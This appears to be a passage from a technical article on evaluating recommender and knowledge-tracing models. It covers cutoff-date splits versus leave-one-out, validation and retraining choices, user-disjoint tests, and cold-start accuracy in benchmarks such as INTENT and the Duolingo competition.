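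### Why the first event after the cutoff is unusual

Most people use a service in short bursts with long breaks between them, so a fixed cutoff date is much more likely to fall in a break. Suppose someone listens for an hour every day and starts a new track every three minutes. Only one track in 20 starts a session, but a cutoff at a random time falls outside the session 23 times out of 24, so the next track starts a new session.

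On Zvuk, the median time since the previous event was four days for the first target and 67 seconds for successive targets. On MovieLens-1M, it was 83 days and 22 seconds, respectively. After 83 days, the last film a user rated may be of little use for predicting the next one. Testing on the first target would still be reasonable for a service that makes one recommendation when a customer returns, such as a suggestion on the home page.

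This may explain part of the drops from leave-one-out to a single cutoff in *Flood Warning*, which were 90% on MovieLens-1M and 78% on Amazon beauty with each user's first event after the cutoff as the target. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for checking datasets and splits, made a similar comparison with the last event as the target. SASRec's score fell by 51% on MovieLens-1M, from .186 to .091, and by 39% on Amazon beauty, from .057 to .035. The two papers used different models and preparation steps, so we can't attribute the difference between their results to the target alone.

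### When leave-one-out picks the same model

Choosing among hundreds of configurations is harder than choosing between a few types of model. Gusak and colleagues also took the best configuration of each model, added a simple nearest-neighbour method, and ranked the four. The last, random and successive targets produced similar rankings, which leave-one-out closely matched. The first and all-items targets often produced different rankings. On MovieLens-1M, SASRec ranked highest with the successive target and lowest with the all-items target.

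So a team that used leave-one-out only to choose among these four methods would often have picked the same one as with the more realistic test. The lower correlation matters more for tuning, where many configurations score similarly and small differences decide which one is chosen.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that stayed in first place when the evaluation setup changed. The heuristic needs no training. It looks up which items tended to follow the user's last one or two items, and ranks them mainly by how similar their descriptions are. On three Amazon datasets, it had the highest recall@10 under both leave-one-out and a global cutoff with successive targets.

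The choice of split can change how models rank. Among the five sequential models that Han and colleagues tested with both splits, TIGER had the highest recall on Amazon beauty and sports products under leave-one-out and the lowest under the global cutoff. Ji and colleagues found that adding later years of training data also changed the rankings.

### Choosing the cutoff

A later cutoff leaves more training data and a shorter test period, but fewer test users. The next table gives the number of test users and the length of the test period for four datasets.

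| Events before the cutoff | Beauty | Diginetica | MovieLens-1M | Zvuk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,200 users, 138 days | 12,700 users, 20 days | 1,780 users, 818 days | 10,800 users, 16 days |
| 90% | 6,110 users, 71 days | 6,350 users, 9 days | 1,210 users, 790 days | 8,430 users, 8 days |
| 95% | 3,520 users, 35 days | 3,290 users, 4 days | 810 users, 617 days | 6,570 users, 4 days |
| 97.5% | 1,910 users, 19 days | 1,860 users, 2 days | 550 users, 400 days | 4,730 users, 2 days |

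Testing fewer users makes the score less precise. If individual users' scores have a standard deviation of .25, the 95% margin of error on Diginetica is about .006 with 6,350 users and .011 with 1,860. Leave-one-out tests every user, so it detects small differences between models more easily. But its more precise score comes from targets spread over most of the log, a period of up to 20 years in MovieLens-20M.

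When user histories are short, leave-one-out may not leave more data for training than a cutoff date does, because the two events it holds out per user are a large share of the total. On Beauty, where users average nine events, leave-one-out leaves about 75% of the data for training, while a cutoff at 90% leaves 90% for training and validation together.

The choice of cutoff should start from how long the live model runs between retrainings. If a service retrains every week, the evaluator can set the cutoff a week before the end of the log and then check whether enough users remain. By this standard, a cutoff at 90% works well for Zvuk and Diginetica, which then have test periods of eight and nine days and thousands of users. It works poorly for MovieLens-1M, where most ratings come from the first few months and the last 10% cover more than two years, because few live models go that long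 without retraining. Even a cutoff at 97.5% leaves a test period of 400 days with only 550 users, so no cutoff makes this dataset a good test of a service that retrains every week.

The evaluator should set the rule for choosing the cutoff date before scoring any model, so that a good score can't influence the choice. Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues did this in *INTENT* (2026).

### Choosing the validation data

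The validation data also have to come from before the cutoff. Gusak and colleagues compared three ways to choose them, which would work as follows for the music service.

| Validation data | What the evaluator holds out | What remains for training |
|---|---|---|
| A second cutoff | All events in September | All events up to 31 August |
| Last event before the test | Each listener's last event before 1 October | All earlier events of each listener |
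| Random users | The full histories of some listeners | All other listeners' events up to 30 September |

A second cutoff makes validation resemble the test, but it leaves September's data out of training. The other two options keep most of September in training, but validation then has the same leak between users as leave-one-out. The final test doesn't have this leak because all its targets come after the cutoff, but the leak in validation might lead the evaluator to choose a worse model.

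In practice, the three ways of choosing validation data performed about equally well. With successive targets in the test, the mean Kendall correlation between validation and test scores was .82 with a second cutoff and the last event as the validation target, .82 with each user's last event before the test, and .80 with random users. The choice of target within the validation period mattered far more. The correlation was .59 with the first event after the second cutoff and .44 with all items. Using successive targets for validation as well gave .83, so the last event is nearly as good, and it needs much less computation.

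### Retraining before the test

After choosing the settings, the evaluator can retrain the model on the training and validation data combined. Companies normally do this before deploying a model, but academic papers often skip it or don't mention it. Gusak and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on SASRec. The table gives NDCG@10 with successive targets in the test.

| Validation data | Beauty, before retraining | Beauty, after | Diginetica, before retraining | Diginetica, after |
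|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second cutoff | .022 | .040 | .149 | .160 |
| Last event before the test | .036 | .039 | .147 | .129 |
| Random users | .040 | .040 | .159 | .158 |

On Beauty, the second cutoff came 61 days before the test. Without retraining, the model hadn't trained on any data from those two months, and it scored .022. Retraining raised its score to .040, an increase of 82%. The model validated on random users scored .040 without retraining, because it had already trained on most of the recent events. Retraining makes the training data both more recent and larger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

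The validation score supports the importance of recent training data. The model with the second cutoff scored .044 in validation, when it was predicting events directly after its training period. It scored half that in the test two months later, and nearly regained its validation score after retraining.

A score of .022 would therefore understate live performance by almost half for a service that retrains just before deployment. Retraining matters less for comparing models. When validation used a second cutoff or random users, the rankings before and after retraining had Kendall correlations between .6 and .9, and the same configuration usually ranked first in both.

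Retraining can also lower the score, as it did on Diginetica when each user's last event served as validation data. Because retraining uses the validation data, none remain to show when to stop. A common solution is to reuse the number of passes through the data that worked best in the first run.

### One name for different tests

Gusak and colleagues examined 75 papers on sequential recommendation from three conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only five (6.7%) combined a global cutoff with next-item targets. Another 16% used a global cutoff with targets that did not fit next-item prediction, and 77.3% used a form of leave-one-out. Software may be one reason so few papers combined a global cutoff with next-item targets, because only one of eight popular libraries, RecPack, directly supported doing so.

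In a broader 2026 survey, Mancino and colleagues covered 517 papers on all kinds of recommendation, published between 2001 and 2024. They counted each dataset in each paper separately, for a total of 1,497 cases.

| Split | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Random share of events | 35.8% |
| One random event per user | 21.2% |
| Last event per user | 14.5% |
| Later events, by a global date or within each user's history | 12.3% |
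| Split supplied with the dataset or copied from earlier work | 8.4% |
| Mixed methods and cross-validation | 4.1% |
| Not stated | 3.7% |

Random splits account for 57% of all cases, but only about 10% in sequential recommendation. True global cutoffs make up less than 12.3%, because that figure also includes splits that hold out the last part of each user's history. A paper might describe either kind as a "temporal split with 80% for training", but only a global cutoff date prevents the leak between users.

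Tests that share a cutoff rule can still differ in their targets and validation data. Han and colleagues put 90% of events before the cutoff, predict every later event in turn, and validate on each user's last event after a second cutoff. *Faster and Memory-Efficient Training of Sequential Recommendation Models for Large Catalogs* (2025) also describes a 90% split, but there only each user's last event is a test target, and the last events of a random 5% of users are used for validation. Scores from the two tests would not be comparable, even for the same model on the same data.

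Data preparation can have an even larger effect. Volodkevich and colleagues kept the model, the 90% cutoff and the last-event target the same. When they left immediate repeats in the data, SASRec's NDCG@10 on Zvuk rose from .153 to .265, because it is easy to predict that someone will play the same track again. Whether those predictions should count depends on whether the service wants to recommend repeats. On Dressipi, a fashion dataset, items absent from training made up a third of the targets when they were kept, and the score fell from .134 to .097.

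Evaluators can make such decisions without noticing when they leave software settings unchanged. By default, RecTools' *TimeRangeSplitter*, which splits a log by date, removes from the test any new users, new items and items the user has already seen.

Researchers often remove users and items with fewer than five events, and the order of these two steps can change which data remain. Suppose a user has five purchases, one of them an item that only three people bought. Removing rare items first leaves the user with four purchases, so the user is removed too. Removing inactive users first keeps the user in the data. On Amazon electronics reviews, Schnabel found that the order changed the number of users by about 22,000. Schnabel's solution is to repeat both steps until every remaining user and item meets the minimum, which gives the same result in either order. Mancino and colleagues counted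 429 cases in which researchers filtered both users and items. The researchers almost never stated whether they had repeated the steps.

If these filters count events over the whole log, they also use future information. A customer with two purchases before the cutoff stays in the test only if they make three more after it. A live service can't identify those customers in advance, and it has to serve the others as well. Mancino and colleagues therefore recommend setting such filters from the training data alone. Gusak and colleagues and Volodkevich and colleagues both filtered before splitting, so even their more realistic tests leave out people who soon stopped using the service. Neither group measured how much this changed the scores.

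### What a report must state

Volodkevich and colleagues suggest making a split repeatable by assigning the data to four groups: events used for training, events given to the model as input, events it must predict (the targets), and events the evaluator excluded. An event can be a target and later an input. The following description would let someone else rebuild the test for the music service.

| What to state | Example |
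|---|---|
| Data | The file's name and version, with events from 1 January to 31 October 2025 |
| Filters, in order | Remove immediate repeats everywhere, then remove tracks with fewer than five plays from the training data only |
| Cutoff | 1 October 2025, 00:00 UTC, with events at exactly that time in the test |
| Events with the same timestamp | Keep their order in the original file |
| Input | All of the listener's events before the target, including those after the cutoff |
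| Targets | Every event from the cutoff onwards, in turn |
| New listeners | Include them, but use their first event only as input |
| New tracks | Include them, and count a track that the model can't rank as a miss |
| Validation | Train up to 31 August and predict each listener's last event in September |
| Retraining | Train again on all events before 1 October, with the number of passes that worked best in validation |
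| Ranking | Rank the whole catalogue, including tracks the listener has already played |
| Averaging | Average within each listener, then across listeners |
| Size | The number of listeners and targets, and the share of each that is new |

Small details, such as the exact time of the cutoff, can affect results. Amazon reviews have only a date, so if the cutoff falls on a busy day, moving it slightly can put all of that day's reviews on the other side. The order of events with the same timestamp can also matter. When Volodkevich and colleagues shuffled them in MovieLens-1M under leave-one-out, SASRec's score fell by 9.5%, but they saw no such effect with a global cutoff.

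The most reliable way to share a split is to publish the row numbers in each of the four groups and the code that produced them. If a dataset's licence forbids sharing the rows, other people can still use the code and the number of events in each group to check that they have rebuilt the same test.

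## Testing on users the model has never seen

Splitting the data at a cutoff date can leave the same people in both the training and test sets. In the music service's test, most of October's listeners would also have played tracks earlier, so the model would have trained on their histories. If part of its score comes from what it has stored about those particular people, the score overstates how well it will serve newcomers. Schnabel counted first-time users in five public datasets of ratings and reviews. They arrived on at least 93% of days, at average rates from about four a day in the smallest MovieLens dataset to more than 700 a day in Amazon electronics reviews.

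### How a model memorises a person

A decision tree sorts data through a series of yes-or-no splits, and it can split on the user's identifier if that is one of the inputs. Suppose Carla missed 30% of the words in a language app's training data and Dan missed 5%. The tree can put Carla and other weak learners on one branch and Dan on another, then predict more mistakes for Carla on every word. This takes few splits, even with thousands of learners. In the software that Rich and colleagues used for the Duolingo competition, a single split can divide all the identifiers into two groups, chosen according to the model's current errors.

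A new learner, Eva, has an identifier that belongs to neither group. The software still has to send her down one of the branches, so this part of her prediction is not based on anything about her. Even if she misses eight of her first ten words, this part will not change, because her identifier remains unknown until the developer retrains the model.

Many recommenders instead store a vector, a short list of numbers, for each user and each item. To predict a rating, they multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add the results. Suppose a thriller has the vector (1, 0), a comedy (0, 1) and a comic thriller (0.5, 0.5). For a user with the vector (5, 2), the predicted ratings are 5, 2 and 3.5. A user absent from training has no vector, so the model can't predict their ratings. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) handles such users by keeping the item vectors fixed and fitting a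 new vector to each newcomer's first few ratings. Someone who gives the thriller a 5 and the comedy a 2 would get the vector (5, 2), and the model could then predict 3.5 for the comic thriller.

Models such as SASRec and the one in *Deep Knowledge Tracing* store nothing specific to individual users. They compute a user's current state from the input history, using the same parameters for everyone, so they can process Eva's ten answers just as they process Carla's. They still need some history. For users with none, recommenders usually rely on other information, such as demographics, according to *Single-Branch Network Architectures to Close the Modality Gap in Multimodal Recommendation* (Ganhör, Moscati et al., 2025).

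### The learner's identifier in the Duolingo models

The Duolingo competition rewarded models for memorising individual learners, because every learner in the test data was also in the training data. The learner's identifier ranked second among the inputs to the winning team's decision trees in all three tracks. Osika and colleagues inferred from this that the trees could often build a separate branch for each learner, and that the model would do worse on new learners. The trees in the French track were large enough to do this, since each could have up to 2,400 end points and there were about 1,200 learners.

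For a live service, Osika and colleagues suggested replacing the identifier with inputs that summarise the learner's history, or using a recurrent network, which computes such a summary itself. Their own recurrent network would not have solved the problem unchanged because, like the other half of their winning entry, it used the identifier, which it received as a learned vector.

Rich and colleagues measured what the identifier contributed by removing groups of inputs and retraining their model. The identifier alone provided most of the predictive power that all the user inputs provided together. The other user inputs, which described study habits, helped only when the identifier was removed. A model trained with the identifier may therefore not learn to use the inputs that would still work for a new user.

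These experiments also give a loose limit on how much the identifier helped. With all the user features removed, including the identifier, the model's AUC stayed well above the .787 it reached without the device, session type, exercise format and response time. But the model still had each learner's past mistakes on each word and had trained on other answers from the same learners. Neither team scored its model on learners absent from training, so the loss both teams expected remains unmeasured.

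### A cold-start test with two learners

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019) later tried such a test on the same data in *Multi-task Learning for Low-resource Second Language Acquisition Modeling*. They found two English speakers who were learning both Spanish and French, removed these learners' Spanish answers from the training and development data, and trained several models. They then measured the models' AUCs on those two learners' answers in the Spanish test. The table compares these AUCs with the models' AUCs on all learners in the Spanish test after training on all the data.

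| Model | Everyone | The two removed learners |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' logistic regression | .746 | .765 |
| Decision trees from New York University | .835 | .751 |
| Neural network from singsound | .835 | .771 |
| Hu and colleagues' network, trained on Spanish only | .837 | .770 |
| Hu and colleagues' network, trained on all three tracks | .839 | .881 |

The three stronger models trained only on Spanish scored between .064 and .084 lower on the removed learners than on everyone. This is weak evidence that the models do worse on new users, because the two columns cover different people and the second covers only two learners. Those two had 293 words in the test, 274 of them from one person. If about one word in seven was a mistake, the 95% margin of error on an AUC of .77 is roughly .09, even if we treat every word as independent. The logistic regression, which also received the learner's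 identifier, scored higher on the removed learners than on everyone.

The network trained on all three tracks did best, but it had already trained on the two learners' French answers under the same identifiers. Its lead of .11 over the Spanish-only version suggests that what a model stores about a learner in one language is useful in another, although 274 words from one person are too few to show how useful.

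Hu and colleagues also sorted the vectors the network had stored for each learner into four clusters, and found that the clusters separated learners with high accuracy from those with low accuracy. The model had therefore memorised, at least in part, how good each learner was, which is enough to produce a respectable AUC when a test pools many people.

### Splitting by person

A user-disjoint split puts all of a person's events in the same part of the data, so the model can't store facts about test users during training. The model then predicts each test user's events in turn, using the earlier ones as input without updating its parameters. Some papers call this a test of "strong generalisation", and use "weak generalisation" for a test on users who were also in training.

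Knowledge tracing studies commonly use user-disjoint splits, which keep test students out of training. Padi and colleagues put 70% of students in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test set, and repeat this five times with a new random order. *Assessing the Performance of Online Students* (2021) divides the students into five groups and tests on each group in turn, so every student is in the test set exactly once. Five independent draws of 20% leave about a third of students (0.8⁵, or 33%) out of every test set and include others more than once.

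Recommendation research seldom tests models on unseen users. Mancino and colleagues class cold-start tests that first divide users into disjoint groups as mixed methods, which together account for only 4.1% of the cases in their survey. Many recommenders can't be tested this way. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that methods storing a representation of each user can't produce output for anyone else. *When Newer is Not Better* (2023) used a user-disjoint split to compare recommenders and included only two neural models, because few could make recommendations for unseen users. Finding that a model can't serve new users is itself a useful result for a service that has many of them.

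The split must put all of a person's data in either training or test, and the identifiers in a single file may not be enough to ensure this. Rich and colleagues trained one of their models on all three Duolingo tracks together. If an evaluator split each track separately, the two bilingual learners in Hu and colleagues' test could end up in both the Spanish test data and the French training data. Someone who opens a second account after forgetting a password causes the same problem and is harder to detect.

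The developer also has to decide what to do with the user identifier during training. Leaving it in would hurt predictions for new users in two ways, because the model would lack their identifiers and might have learned to make too little use of the history. The simplest solution is to remove the identifier. Another is to replace it with "unknown" in a random share of the training rows, so that the model learns to predict both with and without it.

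### Why the split also needs a cutoff date

A user-disjoint split can still leave other users' events in the training data that happened after the test events. A new user of a live service is absent from the training data and also arrives after it ends, so a realistic test has to meet both conditions.

Suppose the music service holds out 10% of its listeners and sets the cutoff so that 80% of all plays come before it. If the held-out listeners are as active as the rest, the plays divide as follows.

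| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of listeners | 72% of plays, used for training | 18%, known users in a new period |
| 10% held out | 8%, new users in the training period | 2%, new users in a new period |

Only the last 2% resembles predictions for newcomers in live use. The other two test groups help explain the result. If scores are low only after the cutoff, the problem is the passage of time, and if they are low only for held-out listeners, the problem is that the model wasn't trained on their data.

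*HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tested recommenders in all four of these ways. The study merged Amazon reviews from 33 product categories into one history per user, set the cutoff at 2020, and trained each model on 100,000 users. In tests before the cutoff, the models predicted each user's last event. In tests after it, they predicted every event in turn. The table gives NDCG@10 for the two best models, SASRec and BERT4Rec.

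| Test | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Known users, before the cutoff | .252 | .264 |
| New users, before the cutoff | .178 | .118 |
| Known users, after the cutoff | .029 | .011 |
| New users, after the cutoff | .031 | .011 |

Splitting only by user would have given SASRec a score of .178, nearly six times its score for new users after the cutoff. Part of this gap comes from the different targets, but splitting by user isn't enough to make a test realistic.

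### The same model on known and new users

The first two rows of the table compare the same model's performance on known and new users from the same period, which the Duolingo teams never did. SASRec scored 29% lower on new users, and BERT4Rec scored 55% lower. BERT4Rec was better than SASRec for known users but worse for new ones, so testing only on known users would have led to choosing the worse model for new users.

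Neither model has a vector or any other parameter for individual users, so the drop must have another cause. The models may have memorised histories instead of identifiers. In training, a model learns to predict the third item in Carla's history from the first two, then the fourth from the first three. When the model is tested on the last item, nearly all of its input is a sequence it has already fitted. This advantage would shrink after the cutoff, as Carla made purchases that were not in the training data.

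Alternatively, the new users may have been harder to predict. Goel and colleagues drew them from people who had reviewed something after the cutoff, whereas the known users came from the remaining pool. Only 1% of the new users kept to a single product category, compared with 11% in training, and 33% of their test events involved rare items, compared with 19%. Known users tested after the cutoff also had to have come back, so the two groups would be more alike in that test, and their scores were almost the same. Both explanations fit the four rows, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

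The absolute scores are also uncertain, because the models probably ranked many more items than the paper describes. According to the paper, the models ranked each target against 100 randomly drawn items. With 101 candidates, even a random ranking would place about 99% of targets in the top 100, but SASRec placed only 47% there for known users before the cutoff.

An older comparison gave mixed results. *The Deconfounded Recommender* fitted vectors for new users as described above and tested several recommenders that ignore the order of events. On a Yahoo dataset of song ratings, a standard method predicted ratings less accurately for new users, with a mean squared error of 2.307 against 1.963 for existing users. But its NDCG was higher for new users (.802 against .772), as was the share of well-liked songs in its top five (.792 against .540). The ranking task may have been easier for new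 users. If some of a new user's ten test ratings were used to fit the vector, fewer songs remained to rank, so a larger share of them fit into the top five. A fair comparison requires candidate lists of the same length for existing and new users.

### The seven test cells of INTENT

The INTENT benchmark draws known and new users from the same population. Kvist and colleagues hold out a 10% sample of each dataset's users, split the events at a cutoff date, and record whether each target item occurred in training. Combining the two kinds of user, two periods and two kinds of item gives seven test cells, not eight, because known users' past events are the training data and so can't contain new items.

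| User | Period | Target item | Users, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Past | Seen | 15.9 million |
| Known | Future | Seen | 5.4 million |
| Known | Future | New | 1.7 million |
| New | Past | Seen | 1.8 million |
| New | Past | New | 112,000 |
| New | Future | Seen | 590,000 |
| New | Future | New | 184,000 |

The top row repeats training events, so it measures only how well a model has fitted its training data. The bottom row covers the hardest case, such as a customer who joins in July and buys a product that went on sale that month. Kvist and colleagues use a cell to rank models on a dataset only if the cell has at least 1,000 users in that dataset. The only shortfalls are in the cell for new users choosing new items before the cutoff, which has 75 users on MicroLens and 471 on H&M.

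The benchmark is meant for banks, which want to predict a customer's next transaction, but it contains no bank data. Kvist and colleagues examined 59 families of public datasets and kept five. They rejected 19 because they had no calendar time that could order the events. The same requirement ruled out the largest public bank dataset, whose publishers had added random noise to the dates to protect customers. Most of the other rejected families duplicated something a selected dataset already offered.

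| Dataset | Content | Events | Cutoff | Days in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Home and kitchen reviews | 67.4 million | September 2022 | 377 |
| KuaiRand | Short videos | 323.5 million | 6 May 2022 | 2 |
| MicroLens | Short videos with text, images and sound | 9.1 million | September 2022 | 11 |
| H&M | Clothing purchases | 31.8 million | July 2020 | 83 |
| REES46 | Views, baskets and purchases in an online shop | 411.7 million | April 2020 | 29 |

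No single cutoff date could serve all five datasets, because H&M and REES46 end in 2020 and KuaiRand begins in 2022, so Kvist and colleagues used a rule to choose each cutoff. They aimed to put 80% of all events in training and accepted anything from 75% to 85%. Since 10% of users never enter training, about 89% of events have to come before the cutoff to reach 80% (0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80). They considered the first day of each month, or every day if the log covered 62 days or fewer, and chose the middle qualifying date. If the first of March, April, May, June and July all qualified, the cutoff would be 1 May. Applying the rule again within the training period gives the validation cutoff.

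The tests follow the same rule but aren't necessarily equally hard. The KuaiRand test covers two days and the Amazon test covers more than a year, so a difference in their results may come from the length of the test period as much as from the platform.

### Four models in the INTENT cells

Kvist and colleagues tested two simple methods and two neural networks. Each had to rank the whole catalogue.

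- *Popularity* combines how often the user has chosen each item, with a weight of 0.7, and how often everyone chose it in training.
- *Repeat-last* puts the user's previous item first and ties all the others.
- *SASRec* is the sequential model described earlier, with a learned vector for every item in the training data.
- *SASRec-F* builds each item's vector from words in its title, category and brand, plus a vector for the item itself if it was in training. Training leaves out the item's own vector half the time, so that the model learns to rank items from their descriptions alone.

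When known users chose seen items after the cutoff, SASRec had the highest score on every dataset. On H&M its NDCG@10 was .034, twice that of the popularity method. When the same users chose new items, SASRec scored zero because it has no vectors for items absent from training. Repeat-last then led on four datasets, and on MicroLens only SASRec-F scored above zero. The results for new users followed the same pattern. A leaderboard that averaged these results would hide SASRec's inability to recommend new items.

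Whether a user was new to the model made almost no difference. After the cutoff, SASRec's score for new users was within 4% of its score for known users on every dataset, and none of the four models' scores differed significantly between the two groups. The test period mattered much more, with SASRec scoring 25% to 68% lower on seen items after the cutoff than before it. Kvist and colleagues measured this drop on new users only, so the model had not trained on any of the test events from either period.

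Item descriptions did little to help SASRec-F predict new items, except on MicroLens, where its score on new items was 112% of its score on seen items. That figure was only 10% on H&M and 4% on REES46. Its score on new items was nearly zero on Amazon, despite the product titles, and zero on KuaiRand, because the descriptions were too coarse to tell new videos apart. On seen items, it scored 7% to 66% lower than SASRec.

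### Changed behaviour or a failing model

A score can fall after the cutoff because the model no longer fits or because people have become harder to predict. Repeat-last helps tell these causes apart because it learns nothing from the training data. In a large catalogue, it scores 1 when the user chooses the same item again and practically 0 otherwise, so its average NDCG@10 is the share of choices that repeat the previous one. If that share is 10% before the cutoff and 6% after it, the score falls by 40%, which can only come from a change in what people did or in how the platform recorded it.

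Repeat-last lost between 21% and 64% of its score across the cutoff on Amazon, H&M and REES46. On H&M, it lost 29%, while SASRec lost 41%. If the change in behaviour also lowered SASRec's score by 29%, it would account for 29 of the 41 percentage points, and the model's failure to adapt would account for the other 12. By this reasoning, Kvist and colleagues attribute most of the loss on these three datasets to changed behaviour.

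The Amazon result shows a limit of this method. Repeat-last lost 64% of its score and SASRec only 27%, so subtracting repeat-last's loss from SASRec's would give a negative loss. Repeat purchases evidently declined much more than the patterns that SASRec uses. Repeat-last tracks only one habit, and others may change more or less. Using several simple methods together would capture more of these changes. On KuaiRand, repeat-last hardly changed while the popularity method lost 92% of its score, which suggests that people rewatched videos as before but that different videos had become popular.

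Repeat-last can also predict new items correctly. In the REES46 data, a customer might view a new kettle, put it in the basket and buy it, which counts as three events with the same item. The method misses the first event and predicts the next two correctly. Its high scores on this data come partly from the shop recording a single purchase as several events.

### What a model with user vectors would lose

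The 4% result doesn't show that models in general handle new users well. Kvist and colleagues point out that none of their four models had a parameter for individual users, so this part of the benchmark remains untested. SASRec computes everything from the user's history, so it doesn't need a parameter learned for that user in training. A model that relies on such parameters, like the winning Duolingo entry, might do much worse in the same cells.

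INTENT's held-out users are also new to the model but not necessarily to the service. A held-out customer may have shopped at H&M for a year before the cutoff, and the model receives those purchases as input. Someone who joined yesterday has no such history, and INTENT doesn't score a user's first event. Accuracy over a new user's first few events, such as a student's first few answers, therefore needs a separate test.

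An evaluator can measure the value of a stored identity by training the same model twice. With the Duolingo data, the evaluator could choose 260 of the 2,600 learners in the English track. The first version trains on earlier exercises from all 2,600 learners, except for some set aside from the other 2,340. The second version trains without the 260 but includes the exercises that were set aside, so that both versions train on the same amount of data. Both then predict the same later exercises by the 260 learners, with the same earlier answers as input. Any difference between their results beyond the normal variation between training runs comes from having trained on those learners.

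## Measuring first interactions and matching the live mix of users

A user-disjoint split tests a model on new users, but most of the predictions can still come late in long histories. Suppose the test set has 1,000 students with 100 answers each, and a model predicts every answer from the earlier ones. Each student's first five answers make up only 5% of the predictions. Model A gets 60% of these early predictions right and 75% of the later ones, for an overall accuracy of .7425. Model B gets 70% and 74.5% right, for .7428. Their overall accuracy is practically equal, but B is much better during a new student's first few questions.

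### Scores by number of past events

To see this difference, the evaluator can count how many of the user's events the live system could have read before each prediction, group the predictions by that count, and score each group separately. The groups might be 0, 1, 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 or more past events, with narrower groups at the low end because each new event adds most when the history is short. Events after the prediction don't count, so a customer who eventually makes 50 purchases belongs in the 0 group at the start of their first visit.

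The comparison can be distorted because different people contribute to different groups. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ASSISTments. In the 2009 data, students typically moved on from a skill after three right answers in a row, and earlier research found that only a third to a half of them remained by the eighth question. Those who remained were still struggling. A change in the score between the first and eighth questions could therefore be due to students leaving. The evaluator can check this by plotting a second curve for only the people who reach the last group. That curve follows the same people throughout, but it doesn't estimate live performance, because nobody can tell at the start who will reach the last group.

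The type of question can also affect AUC. In the same study, DKT had an AUC of .808 on fill-in-the-blank questions and .695 on multiple-choice questions with one right answer. If a course opens with multiple-choice questions, the model's early AUC may be low for that reason alone.

### How well models predict new students' early answers

Bhattacharjee and Wayllace (2025), in *Cold Start Problem*, trained three models on past students and tested them on new ones, using the ASSISTments 2009, 2015 and 2017 datasets. From each dataset they held out five random sets of ten students and trained on everyone else. Besides DKT, they tested DKVMN, which stores an estimate of the student's mastery of each concept and updates it after every answer, and SAKT, which uses attention to find the most relevant past answers. They plotted accuracy from the third question to the 20th or, in some tests, the 30th.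 On the 2009 and 2015 data, DKT's accuracy started between .45 and .60 and rose to about .75.

Ten students are too few to estimate such a curve precisely. If each point covers one answer per student, an accuracy of .60 has a 95% margin of error of about .30. Pooling all five sets would reduce it to about .14.

Zhang, Baker and colleagues used far more students when they repeated a 2021 analysis on FoundationalASSIST, which has answers from 2019 to 2024. They kept the four most practised skills and the 4,743 students who answered at least eight questions on one of them. They divided the students into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They compared DKT and DKVMN with two older models. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill, allowing for lucky guesses and slips. Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) is a logistic regression on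 the student's past right and wrong answers for the skill. The table gives each model's AUC by question number within a skill.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | .482 | .659 | .688 | .712 | .741 |
| PFA | .498 | .657 | .688 | .705 | .737 |
| DKT | .635 | .698 | .717 | .738 | .760 |
| DKVMN | .633 | .702 | .717 | .737 | .759 |

BKT and PFA use only earlier answers on the same skill. On the first question there are none, so these models give every student the same prediction and can't do better than chance. BKT's .482 is probably a side effect of the five-way split. When the students in one test group do unusually badly, the students in the other four do slightly better than average, so the model predicts a higher success rate for the weaker group.

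DKT's lead over BKT shrinks from .153 on a student's first question on a skill to .039 on the second and .019 on the eighth. A program that introduces a new skill every few questions would therefore gain much more from DKT than one where students practise the same skill for weeks. But students averaged 26 questions per skill, so DKT may already have had dozens of their answers on the other three skills when it predicted their first answer on a new one. The .635 therefore doesn't measure how well DKT predicts the first answer of someone who has just joined.

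Bhattacharjee and Wayllace followed up their 2025 study with *MAML-KT* (2026), in which they tried to improve early predictions with meta-learning. They trained a network similar to DKT so that one or two small updates to its parameters, based on a new student's first few answers, would improve its predictions of that student's later answers. They tested it on sets of 10, 20 and 50 new students and averaged the accuracy over questions 3 to 10 and 11 to 15. The table gives the averages over the five sets of 50 students. "Best standard model" means whichever of DKT, DKVMN and SAKT did best on each set.

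| Dataset | MAML-KT, questions 3–10 | Best standard model, 3–10 | MAML-KT, 11–15 | Best standard model, 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | .774 | .754 | .784 | .770 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | .792 | .777 | .808 | .794 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | .692 | .681 | .696 | .672 |

MAML-KT had the highest accuracy on all 15 sets of 50 students over questions 3 to 10, though its lead was small. The results for 20 students are less reliable. For two sets from the 2017 data, the published table marks MAML-KT as best even though its accuracy is lower than the runner-up's. The same two figures appear in the results for 50 students, which suggests a copying error.

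An average over eight questions can also hide a weakness in MAML-KT. In the 2017 data, many students met new skills around questions 6 to 8, and MAML-KT briefly did worse than SAKT at question 8. It had adapted to each student's answers on earlier skills, which were less useful for the new ones.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes*, scored the first five answers separately. They used data from 1,343 students on a tablet-based mathematics platform and held out 20% of the students for testing. The table gives the AUC for six of their ten models without the extra information about students' working, which was the paper's main focus. StableKT is an attention-based model designed for long histories.

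| Model | All answers | First five answers |
|---|---|---|
| stableKT | .674 | .652 |
| AKT | .652 | .622 |
| SAINT | .620 | .623 |
| DKT | .617 | .607 |
| DKVMN | .605 | .588 |
| SAKT | .582 | .576 |

Nine of the ten models did worse on the first five answers than on all answers, but none lost more than .031. This comparison understates the difference between early and late predictions because the average student gave only about 17 answers, so the first five make up a large part of the total. Scores also had little room to fall, since even the best model was only moderately accurate with longer histories.

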